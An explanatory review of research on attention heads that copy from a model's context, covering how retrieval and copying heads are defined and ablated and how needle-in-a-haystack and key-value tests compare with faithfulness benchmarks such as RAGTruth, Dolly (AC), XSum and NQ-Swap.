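# Synthetic retrieval benchmarks and realistic faithfulness tests in the study of copying heads

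## Attention heads that copy from the context, and two ways of testing them

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that carry information from one place in a text to another. Llama-2-7B, a fairly small open model used in much of the research, has 1,024 of them. Some heads appear to copy words from the prompt into the answer. Interpretability researchers have studied these heads since 2021, partly because people so often ask models to work from a supplied text. A user might paste in a contract and ask about the notice period, or a search step might find five documents and pass them to the model with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In both cases, the user wants an answer from the documents, not from the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training.

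Much of the evidence about these heads comes from artificial tasks, in which an experimenter hides a sentence in a long text and the model has to recite it. Whether this evidence applies to ordinary answers and summaries depends on exactly what a head does and what each test measures.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model writes text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network, which both read the vectors and add their results back in. The feed-forward network works on each position in the text separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

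The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the model uses these to choose the next token.

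Because every component adds to the stream, a token's logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, each feed-forward network, and the original token vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum out in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Researchers can use it to measure how far a particular head directly pushed the model toward a particular word. This measurement excludes the head's indirect effects through what later layers compute.

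### How a head reads and writes

A head performs two operations. The query-key circuit, or QK circuit, decides where the head reads. The output-value circuit, or OV circuit, decides what it writes once it has read. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ as it enters the layer, $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that makes up the OV circuit, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The shares for each $i$ add up to one. They come from the QK circuit:

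$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $X_{\le i}$ stacks the vectors of all positions up to $i$, and $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. The head compares the current vector with each of the others and gives the most weight to the best matches.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, planted a sentence recommending eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco in long, unrelated texts. Suppose someone asks for the recommendation and the model has generated its answer up to "eat a", with "sandwich" being a single token. In this example, with invented numbers, the QK circuit of one head at the position of "a" puts a weight of 0.8 on "sandwich" in the planted sentence and spreads the other 0.2 over the rest of the text. The OV circuit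 transforms the vector at "sandwich" into one that would add 5 to the logit of "sandwich" if the attention weight were 1. The head therefore adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to that logit, which multiplies the odds of "sandwich" against any token whose logit the head doesn't change by about 55.

The head needs both halves to copy. If the attention weight is 0.05, the head adds only 0.25 to the correct logit, which hardly matters. If the weight is 0.8 but the OV circuit turns "sandwich" into something unrelated, the head adds nothing to the correct logit, even though its attention pattern would look the same as when it copied.

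### Induction heads

A head at "a" can find "sandwich" even though the two tokens have little in common. Elhage and colleagues worked out how this can happen in a two-layer model without feed-forward networks. A head in the first layer copies some information about the previous token into each position. The position of "sandwich" then contains information about the "a" before it, which a head in the second layer can match on. The researchers named the second-layer head an induction head.

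*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives a working definition of induction heads, based on their behavior when a model sees a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head raises the logit of "sat".

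The token "a" may occur hundreds of times in a long document, so a head must use more than the one preceding token to locate the right "sandwich". Wu and colleagues took the induction head as one of their starting points and looked for heads that copy conditionally, depending on the question.

### Retrieval heads and copying heads

The definition of an induction head covers both its attention and its output. Later research tends to emphasize one or the other, and the two resulting definitions are easy to confuse.

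Researchers identify a *retrieval head* by its behaviour. Wu and colleagues plant a sentence in the context, ask the model for it, and record the attention of every head while the model answers. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) restates their criterion as two conditions: the token the head attends to most is in the planted sentence, and it is the same token the model is generating at that step. A head's retrieval score is the share of the planted answer's tokens for which it meets both conditions, averaged over many tests. Wu and colleagues call the behaviour "copy-paste", but the score measures only where the head attends and what the whole model writes, not what the head's OV circuit does. Finding out whether the head contributed to that output requires removing it.

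A *copying head* is a head that researchers identify by its weights, without running the model on any text. The method comes from Elhage and colleagues. Multiply the matrix that first turns tokens into vectors, $W_E$, by the OV matrix and the unembedding matrix:

$$M = W_E W_{OV} W_U$$

The result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row *s* and column *t* is the amount the head adds to the logit of *t* when it attends fully to *s*. Copying shows up on the diagonal, where each token affects its own logit.

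With 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarize it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted mix of tokens that $M$ maps onto a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue roughly corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's logits when the head attends to them, such as plural nouns, or the same word with and without a capital. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large surplus of positive ones suggests copying. By this standard, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models copy. The calculation takes a lot of compute for larger models, so *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximation.

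Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this statistic. Positive eigenvalues mean copying on average, but some tokens can still lower their own logits. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (3, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1) has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, both positive, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues also mention heads in slightly larger models that copy the gender, number and tense of nearby words rather than the tokens themselves.

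### Why a head can meet one definition and not the other

The behavioural definition is based on attention and the weight-based definition is based on the OV circuit, so they don't necessarily identify the same heads.

The clearest case of attention without copying is a head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Copy Suppression*. When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. The suppression is visible in the weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. McDougall and colleagues did not run a planted-sentence test on the head. If the model wrote the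 planted word despite the suppression, the head could be attending most to that word at the right moment, and it would then receive a retrieval score even though it had made the answer less likely.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a head has copying weights but a given test doesn't activate it. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) calls a head *active* on tokens where it contributes a lot to the residual stream and *dormant* on tokens where it contributes almost nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) discusses a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia-like prose. If such a head had an OV circuit that copies, the eigenvalues would reveal it, but a test that hides a sentence in prose would give the head a score near zero.

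*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compared how much each head attends to the token due to be copied with how much it causes copying. The two measures were significantly correlated but with wide scatter, so attention is a fair guide to copying across many heads but a poor one for any single head. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on prefix matching and on copying, and only seven passed both thresholds. Ten heads that carry an opinion from the prompt into the answer showed no copying.

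That last result points to heads that both definitions miss. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki", because the question asks for a person who must be inferred from the passage. The head gets no retrieval score because the attended token differs from the generated one, and turning a landmark into a name is not copying in the eigenvalue sense either. In non-literal retrieval like this, the model uses a passage's meaning to produce words that it cannot copy from the attended position.

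### Removing heads

Neither definition establishes that a model needs the head. Researchers test this by ablation, in which they disable a component and measure what the model can no longer do. One version sets the head's output to zero. Another, mean ablation, replaces the output with an average value, so that later layers still receive the kind of input they usually get.

Disabling dozens of heads might damage a model regardless of which ones are chosen, so experimenters usually run a random-head control: they ablate an equal number of randomly chosen other heads and compare the results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a clear example. Zeroing every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and a 3-billion-parameter model did little better. Zeroing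 the same number of randomly chosen other heads reduced accuracy little or not at all.

Random heads are an imperfect control because they may be mostly inactive on the task, so a large difference could mean that the chosen heads matter for nearly everything. Gema and colleagues address this by also testing the ablated model on arithmetic and on facts it knows from training. A small drop in performance after ablation is also weak evidence that a head is unimportant, because later components can compensate for its loss. McDougall and colleagues describe two forms of this self-repair: backup heads take over the missing head's function, or a head that suppressed its output stops doing so because that output is gone.

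### Faithfulness and the two kinds of test

An output is faithful if the supplied documents support everything in it, even if it is factually wrong. For example, if a report gives a company's founding year as 1987 when the true year is 1978, a summary that includes the year must repeat the error to be faithful. Output that contradicts the documents, or that they do not support, is a *contextual hallucination*. Sun and colleagues call it RAG hallucination and study it only where the documents are accurate and relevant. This excludes cases like the founding year, but a true statement that the documents do not contain still counts as a hallucination. The "factuality" in the title of Wu and colleagues' paper also means faithfulness, since its example answer, that eating a sandwich is the best thing to do in San Francisco, is not a matter of fact.

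In a synthetic retrieval test, the answer is one known string that the experimenter has put in the context, so scoring is easy. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the model has to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. In a key-value lookup, the model is given a long list of arbitrary pairs and has to return the value for one key. Wu and colleagues planted sentences unrelated to the surrounding text and checked by hand that the model could not answer from what it already knew, so a correct answer had to come from the context.

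A realistic faithfulness test uses grounded generation, in which a model writes an answer or a summary from supplied documents. The model produces several sentences, many different outputs would be acceptable, and good ones usually rephrase their source. The documents often cover topics the model has already learned something about. Someone then has to check each claim in the output against the documents. Sun and colleagues use RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators did this checking.

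A head that is necessary for reciting a planted sentence does not necessarily keep a summary true to its source. Wu and colleagues come close to assuming that it does when they write that the activity of retrieval heads explains whether a model stays faithful to its input or hallucinates. The idea is plausible because a summary needs names, dates and figures from its source, and copying is the obvious way to get them. But *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) warns that a score based on strict copying may miss the heads involved in paraphrasing a passage or reasoning about it, which is much of what summarizing involves. Even a model that copies every figure in a report correctly can add a sentence about next year's prospects that the report does not support.

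## Finding and removing heads with synthetic retrieval tests

Most claims about retrieval heads go back to Wu and colleagues, who used needle-in-a-haystack tests both to find the heads and to check whether a model depends on them. Other researchers use key-value lookup and, instead of examining attention patterns, remove one head at a time and count how many more answers the model gets wrong.

### Scoring a head on one planted answer

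Wu and colleagues call the planted answer the needle and the long text around it the haystack. By their rule, a head copies a token when the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the token that the model is writing. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ is the needle, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

The table shows how an invented head behaves across the answer "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", assuming that each of its ten words is one token.

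| The model writes | The head attends most to | Copy? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
| a | the first token of the prompt | no |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
| in | "Dolores" in the needle | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | yes |
| on | an "on" elsewhere in the haystack | no |
| a | the "a" before "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
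| sunny | "sunny" in the needle | yes |
| day | "day" in the needle | yes |

The head copies seven of the ten tokens, so its score on this test is 0.7. It gets no credit at "in", where it attends to the wrong word in the needle, or at "on", where it attends to the right word outside the needle. The second "a" counts even though the head attends to the first, because the rule compares tokens, not their exact positions.

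The rule doesn't measure how strongly the head attends. A head with 30% of its attention on the right token gets full credit if no other token has more, while a head with 45% on the right token gets none if another token has 46%. A head's score also depends on how well the whole model does. If the model stops after "Dolores Park", no head can score above 0.6 on that test.

### Six hundred tests and a low threshold

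Wu and colleagues prepared three sets of question, needle and haystack. They tested each set at 20 haystack lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and at each length they inserted the needle at 10 depths, from the start of the text to the end, for a total of 600 tests per model. They count a head as a retrieval head if its average score across these tests is above 0.1.

That threshold is low. If the invented head above scored 0.7 in 90 of the 600 tests and zero in the other 510, its average would be 0.105 and it would pass. A head that copied just one or two tokens of the needle in every test would have a similar average. To tell such heads apart, Wu and colleagues also report the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama-2-7B with further training on long texts, 12 heads did so in every test, as did 36 heads in Yi-6B-200K, which is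 from a different model family. Weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park". *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* tracked head scores through a single answer to a question that requires several facts, and these scores also rose and fell as the answer went on.

Although the list of heads is based on only three needles, it seems reliable for the kind of task that produced it. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of needles from 10 to 100 in Mistral 7B, the result did not change. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026), which scores heads for long-range recall in two newer Qwen3 models, also found that a head's score hardly varies from one document to another.

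### Which heads pass

Wu and colleagues ran the procedure on Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen models. Depending on the model, 45% to 73% of heads never copied anything, and another 25% to 52% scored between 0 and 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% passed the threshold, or roughly 30 to 60 heads in a model with 1,024. Very few heads scored above 0.5, meaning they copied most of the needle, but the paper is inconsistent about the share. The text gives 0.1% to 0.8%, while a figure caption gives about 3% for Llama-2-7B-80K.

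Further training leaves the list of heads mostly unchanged. Head scores have a correlation of 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its long-context version, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a larger model that Wu and colleagues presume its developers built from Mistral 7B. Llama-2-7B already had these heads before its long-context training.

The correlations between model families are all below 0.05. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining, but a simpler reason is that the calculation pairs heads by layer and number, and the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Head 19 in layer 16 of a Llama model has no relation to head 19 in layer 16 of a Mistral model, so the correlation would be close to zero even if both families copied in the same way. In practice, a list of heads from a base model is a good guide to its chat version,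 but researchers have to make a new list for each family.

### Masking the heads

To test whether the model needs these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them, starting with the highest scores, and ran needle tests with sentences they had not used to find the heads. Llama-2-7B-80K had an accuracy of 63.6 with the top 20 heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. This 31-point gap is large, given that 20 heads are about 2% of the model's total.

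However, the model still retrieved much of the requested information. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the remaining retrieval heads, which compensate by recovering part of the needle. After they masked about 50 heads, accuracy fell below 50 in all three models they compared. The pattern also held in Jamba, which has attention in only some of its layers.

The random-head control could be stricter. Wu and colleagues describe it only as an equal number of random heads, but high-scoring heads may cluster in certain layers. In the Qwen3 models of *Full Attention Strikes Back*, for example, they are almost all in the second half. If damage to those layers is especially harmful whichever heads one removes, a control that spreads the damage evenly over the model will make the chosen heads look more special than they are. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that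 process images as well as text, deals with this by removing the same number of random heads from each layer. It repeats the draw three times and measures the effect of a set of heads $S$ as

$$E(S) = \bar{r} - t$$

where $t$ is the score without the chosen heads and $\bar{r}$ is the average score over the three random removals. The 31-point gap in Llama-2-7B-80K has the same form but comes from the looser control. It would probably not vanish under the stricter one, since 94.7 is close to a perfect score, but it might shrink.

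### Three kinds of error

The wrong answers fall into three groups. In *incomplete retrieval*, the model gives only part of the needle, for example telling the user to go to Dolores Park on a sunny day without mentioning the sandwich. In *hallucination*, it makes up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. In *wrong extraction*, it copies something irrelevant from the haystack.

As Wu and colleagues masked more heads, the model first began to give incomplete answers. This typically happened once they had masked the heads with scores above 0.4, because the weaker heads that remained could recover only fragments. With further masking, hallucinations became more common until retrieval failed completely. The model could still write a fluent but invented answer about going to the beach, so masking had not simply destroyed its ability to produce language.

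During hallucinations, the retrieval heads attended mainly to the first tokens of the prompt, which researchers call attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is relevant to a head, the weight must still go somewhere. It often goes to the start of the text, where it has little effect on the output. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern even in some hallucinations that occurred without any masking.

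This observation is the main basis for their claim that retrieval heads explain hallucination, but part of it is true by definition. "Golden Gate Bridge" is not in the needle, so no head could get credit for copying it, wherever the head attended. The other part, that the heads were not reading the needle at all, is informative but doesn't explain why they weren't. A head's attention depends on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream, so the original failure may have occurred in those layers. The masking experiment shows that losing these heads is enough to cause hallucinations on this test, but not that hallucinations usually start with them.

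Wrong extraction is also a problem for the claim. Wu and colleagues saw these errors without any masking, when the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the haystack and copied from it.

### Ranking heads by key-value lookup

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, start with a simpler task. They prompt the model to memorize a dictionary with values such as 50 for "present", 0 for "institute", 84 for "scallops" and 67 for "neuropsychiatry", then ask for the value of "scallops".

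Heads are ranked by how much the model's accuracy falls when each one is removed. One head's output is set to zero for 1,000 lookups in dictionaries of 20 pairs, then restored before the next head is tested. This ranking doesn't use attention or the OV circuit, so it differs from both the behavioural definition of a retrieval head and the weight-based definition of a copying head.

The results suggest that copying a value can take two heads with different functions. The first, which Bick and colleagues call a *gather head*, collects information about the key and value within each dictionary line at the line break. The second, an *aggregate head* in a later layer, attends from the end of the prompt to the line breaks, selects the one that matches "scallops", and passes on its value. With 20 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 85.6% when intact, 76% without one particular gather head, and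 62% without one particular aggregate head. The loss from removing the aggregate head grew as the dictionary got longer.

Neither head would score well under Wu and colleagues' rule. When the model writes "84", an aggregate head of this kind attends to a line break, a different token, so it gets no credit. The gather head acts before the answer begins, and the retrieval score counts only what happens during the answer. The score can therefore miss heads that are necessary even for literal copying.

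If two heads can each do the same job, a test that removes one head at a time may show little change for either, and both will rank low. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem in their ablations by masking heads in groups.

### How the format changes the ranking

An experimenter can score a dictionary lookup in two ways. One is to let the model write ten tokens and check whether they include the right value. The other, answer scoring, is to append each value in the dictionary to the prompt in turn and treat the one the model rates most probable as its answer. Bick and colleagues use answer scoring to rank heads. It is cleaner, but the model can only choose a listed value, so the ranking cannot identify heads that prevent made-up answers.

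Bick and colleagues also report that the heads responsible for hallucinations differ from those that enable correct retrieval, and they present this as a disagreement with Wu and colleagues. The two positions may be compatible, because retrieval heads could fail to supply the right value while other heads supply an invented one.

A space at the end of the prompt also affects the results. Under answer scoring, the effects of individual heads show up with 20 to 30 pairs if the prompt ends directly after "is", so that the model has to score the odd string "is84". If the prompt ends with a space, the more natural format, the dictionary has to be much longer before similar effects appear. Bick and colleagues suspect that the space leads the model to spread retrieval over more heads. If so, the apparent dependence on a few heads comes partly from the unusual prompt, and a model may need more heads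 than these tests suggest when it answers in ordinary prose.

### From lookup to other tasks

The ranking also predicts damage on tasks outside the synthetic test. When Bick and colleagues removed the top 30 heads from Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy at extracting information from web pages fell from 90.8% to 74.0%, while its average on benchmarks that mostly test knowledge and common sense fell only from 68.5% to 64.4%. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, web extraction fell from 85.8% to 47.5%. The comparison did not include removing random heads, so the knowledge benchmarks are the available check on general damage.

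The two methods give different results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing the top 20 lookup heads reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 68.1% to 38.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. Bick and colleagues argue that the model needs these heads to match the answer it has chosen with its letter in the prompt. But when Wu and colleagues masked up to 100 retrieval heads in a Mistral model, its score for answering MMLU questions directly stayed between 54% and about 57%. The studies used different models and different lists of heads, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap.

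In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used their earlier ranking to build smaller models. They kept the 10 top-ranked of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B and replaced the rest with recurrent components, which keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at earlier tokens. They then trained the result to imitate the original. The new model reached 95% of the original's average on five tasks that depend on retrieval, compared with 49% for a version with no attention heads.

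One of those five tasks is key-value lookup, which the researchers used to choose the heads. On the other four, recovery ranges from about 66% to 93%, which is still considerable for 2% of the heads. The other components could also have learned new roles while training on 12 billion tokens of text. In a version that kept 20 heads, removing any one of five recurrent components also cut lookup accuracy below 70%. The experiment shows that a model can be rebuilt around a few lookup heads, but not that the original model used only those heads for the five tasks.

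Bick and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and they doubt that their lookup task identifies every head that matters. They write that other kinds of retrieval may rely on components the task misses, such as multi-hop retrieval, in which a model has to find one fact to know what to look for next. *Needle Threading* (2024) includes a multi-hop lookup task in which the first key's value is itself a key, whose value may be another key, and the model has to follow the chain to its end. An ordinary lookup requires only one step, and the prompt names the key.

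*Read the Route* (2026) partly supports this doubt. It looked for heads that identify the person or thing that a description in a question refers to, as a model must do when asked where the director of a certain film was born. It picked out eight of a model's 1,152 heads, all in the middle layers, and found that the model depends on them when it answers two-hop questions from supplied passages. An ordinary lookup test does not require working out what a description refers to, so it might not rank these heads highly. A direct test would rank the same model's heads by both methods and compare the lists.

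### What the tests control, and the limits of literal copying

Synthetic tests are good at excluding memory as the source of the right answer, because no model has learned that "scallops" goes with 84. *DENIAHL* (2024), which studies how the content of a list affects lookup, goes further by using random 32-character strings for both keys and values. The pairs do have to be arbitrary. In another of its variants, each value is the key in capitals ("pr" goes with "PR"), so a model could use the pattern to answer without finding the right entry. In needle tests, a model can still give a wrong answer from memory. "Visit the Golden Gate Bridge" is a sensible reply to a question about San Francisco, which may be why the model gives it when retrieval fails.

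The experimenter also knows exactly where the answer is, so a program can score every head without anyone having to judge whether a head was reading a relevant passage. Running 600 tests on a model with 1,024 heads produces more than 600,000 scores. Marking the answers is also automatic. Wu and colleagues measure how many of the needle's tokens appear in the output. This kind of measure doesn't penalize additions, so a model that recommended the sandwich in full and then invented a price for it would lose no marks.

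Automatic head scores measure only literal copying. Wu and colleagues maintain that retrieval heads do more than this, and they give examples of how masking 100 heads affects paraphrases. One source sentence describes the "crystal-clear waters" of Virelia's Crescent Lake, which are said to heal wounds. With 100 random heads masked, the model writes of the lake's "limpid waters" and keeps most of the meaning, but when the masked heads are retrieval heads, it writes about a silver cascade at a place called "Vire's Crest".

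These examples show that a paraphrase can fail without the heads, but not that the heads do the paraphrasing. An invented name like Virelia has to be copied even when everything around it is reworded, and losing the name could be enough to make the paraphrase fail. Changing "crystal-clear" to "limpid" is non-literal retrieval, so the copying rule can't credit any head for it. Later detectors are meant to credit heads for such steps, but all the masking results above used lists of heads found through literal recitation or lookup.

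## What faithfulness tests measure that synthetic retrieval tests leave out

Two studies that connect attention heads to faithfulness use datasets with quite different standards for judging a model's output. Sun and colleagues used RAGTruth and Dolly (AC). Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) used XSum and NQ-Swap, among others, to test *DeCoRe*, a method for reducing hallucinations.

### RAGTruth

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAGTruth* because most existing collections of hallucinations were artificial. Researchers had provoked the errors, for example with prompts that contradict common knowledge, and such errors can differ a lot from those that models make on their own. Niu and colleagues instead gave six models 2,965 ordinary requests with plain prompts and kept all 17,790 responses. The requests cover three tasks:

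- **Question answering.** The model gets an everyday question and three web passages. It must answer strictly from the passages or reply that it can't.
- **Data-to-text writing.** The model gets a database record for a restaurant or bar, with fields such as parking and Wi-Fi, plus up to three customer reviews. It writes an overview of 100 to 200 words.
- **News summarization.** The model summarizes an article from CNN, the Daily Mail or a more recent news source.

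The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field. They marked the exact words that were hallucinated in each response and classified each passage by type. Two annotators labelled every response independently, and their disagreements were a source of noise that needle tests don't have. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% on which passages were hallucinated. Responses on which they differed considerably received a third review.

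Each hallucination type specifies whether the text conflicts with the source or adds baseless information, and whether the error is evident or subtle. For example, writing that a restaurant delivers when its record mentions only takeout is an evident addition, while giving the hours of a happy hour that a reviewer praised without mentioning its times is a subtle one.

One of the evident conflicts shows how copying can produce an error. A passage on ultrasounds gives 20 to 32 weeks as the best time for a 3D scan and 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. The model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. That range is in the source, so the error resembles the wrong extractions that Wu and colleagues saw in needle tests.

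However, baseless additions were much more common than conflicts, especially in question answering. A failure to copy is a less natural explanation for the additions. If the source doesn't mention delivery, no head can copy the correct information from it, and the model should write nothing on the subject.

The share of responses with at least one hallucination varied widely by task and model:

| Task | All six models | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 |
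|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 29% | 52% | 5% |
| Data-to-text writing | 69% | 86% | 28% |
| News summarization | 30% | 46% | 8% |

The high hallucination rates for data-to-text writing depend partly on a labelling rule. An empty field in a business record means the information is unknown, but models often wrote that the business lacked the feature, and the annotators counted this as a hallucination. The rule accounts for 209 of the 354 passages they marked in GPT-4's overviews. The annotators also noted that some unsupported statements might be true. In question answering, such statements make up about 29% of the marked passages.

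Longer responses generally contained more hallucinations, and in question answering and news summarization the errors tended to come toward the end. Source length mattered only for news, where the average rose from 0.29 hallucinations per summary for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest. Needle tests vary the length of the source but keep the answer short, so they would not reveal errors that become more common as the model writes more.

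RAGTruth is still a standard test set. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it, for example. But its labels apply to particular responses from 2023 models, so studying another model requires new labels. Sun and colleagues had three annotators with graduate-level qualifications judge responses from Llama-3-8B, and *LUMINA* (2025), which describes a hallucination detector, reuses their labels.

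Automatic labelling would be cheaper, but Niu and colleagues found it unreliable at the time. When they asked GPT-4-turbo to find the hallucinated passages, less than a fifth of the text it flagged was hallucinated, according to the annotators. For HalluRAG, a dataset that *LUMINA* also uses, GPT-4o assigned the labels and people verified them.

### Dolly (AC)

Dolly (AC) is part of a benchmark that Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) created for *RefChecker*, a system that checks model responses against a reference text. "AC" stands for "accurate context" and means the supplied text is mostly free of irrelevant material. The examples come from databricks-dolly-15k, a public dataset for training models to follow instructions. They cover summarization, questions about a given text, and information extraction.

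Hu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases for Dolly (AC). They sampled 1,000 examples, collected answers from four models, and had one of those models, Falcon-40B-Instruct, judge whether each answer contained a hallucination. They kept the 100 examples with the highest share of answers judged to contain one. Error rates on Dolly (AC) are therefore a poor guide to how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, but researchers can still use the dataset to test whether a detector tells good responses from bad ones.

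Annotators judged smaller units than in RAGTruth. Another language model broke each response into claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the attack", "reported by Google on" and "January 12, 2010". Six trained annotators then labelled each claim as supported by the text, contradicted by it, or neutral, meaning the text doesn't settle it. Contradictions averaged 6% of claims, compared with 25% when models answered a separate set of questions from memory. About 9% of all claims in the accurate-context set were neutral, so additions seem to outnumber contradictions here as well.

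Hu and colleagues also measured how much of each claim's wording appeared in the source, using sequences of one to four words. The more of a claim the model had copied, the more likely the source was to support it. This is some evidence that copying helps faithfulness, but part of the relationship would exist even if copying didn't help, because a claim about something the source never mentions is unlikely to share much of its wording, however well the model can copy.

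### XSum and its three scores

XSum is a collection of BBC articles for testing summarization. Gema and colleagues used 1,000 of them in their *DeCoRe* experiments and scored the summaries in three ways:

- **ROUGE-L** is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- **BERTScore** matches words by the similarity of the vectors that a language model assigns to them, so a synonym can earn credit.
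- **factKB** is a trained classifier that estimates whether a summary is factually consistent with its article.

Researchers normally calculate ROUGE-L and BERTScore against a reference summary, not against the article, so these scores measure resemblance to the reference. A summary that gets one digit of a year wrong can have almost the same ROUGE-L score as a correct one. Its BERTScore may not fall much either, since the vectors for the two years are likely to be similar. A faithful summary loses points if it selects different facts than the reference does. factKB measures faithfulness more directly, but its score is a model's estimate, and no person checks the individual claims.

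Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed in *HELMET*, a benchmark for models that work with long texts, that ROUGE can give weak and strong models similar scores. On summaries of legal documents, Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, had a ROUGE-L score of 22.0, close to the 23.8 of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of its time. When the researchers had GPT-4o check the summaries claim by claim against the reference, Llama-3.2-1B scored 15.1 and GPT-4o scored 53.5.

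The three XSum scores can also move in opposite directions. Gema and colleagues tested context-aware decoding, an existing method that favours words whose probability rises when the model is given the document. With Llama-3-8B, it raised factKB from 47.6 to 67.2, while ROUGE-L fell from 19.9 to 18.8 and BERTScore hardly changed. Another method, contrastive decoding, favours words to which a large model assigns a higher probability than a small one does. With Llama-3-70B, it raised ROUGE-L slightly but lowered factKB from 61.3 to 54.7. If factKB measures faithfulness correctly, a study that used only ROUGE-L to judge it would have wrongly concluded that context-aware decoding reduced faithfulness and contrastive decoding improved it.

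### NQ-Swap

NQ-Swap tests whether a model follows a document that contradicts what the model learned in training. It takes real questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer, and replaces the answer in the passage with another entity of the same type. For example, a passage might name Marie Curie as the discoverer of penicillin. A model that follows the passage answers "Marie Curie", while one that relies on parametric knowledge answers "Alexander Fleming". A program counts the response as correct if it contains the substituted answer.

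Llama-3-8B scored 60.6% on NQ-Swap, which has altered passages, and 69.7% on NQ-Open, which has similar questions with unaltered passages. This gap is consistent with the model sometimes answering from memory instead of the document. But Llama-3-70B, which presumably remembers more, scored higher on the altered passages (76.1%) than on the unaltered ones (71.1%). The two datasets do not pair each altered passage with its original, so neither difference isolates the effect of memory.

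In other ways, NQ-Swap resembles a needle test. The answer is a short string in a known place, and a model can give it by literal copying. NQ-Swap is useful for studying attention heads because it adds competition from the model's memory while keeping most other features of a synthetic test. Because copying is enough to answer correctly, good results on NQ-Swap do not establish that a model can write a faithful summary.

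### Omissions and additions

The table compares the typical form of each kind of test. Individual datasets can differ.

| | Needle or key-value test | NQ-Swap | RAGTruth or Dolly (AC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant parts of the source | Usually one | Usually one | Often several |
| Wording of a good answer | Literal | Literal | Often reworded |
| Parametric knowledge | Little help or competition | Opposes the document | Can agree, conflict or add |
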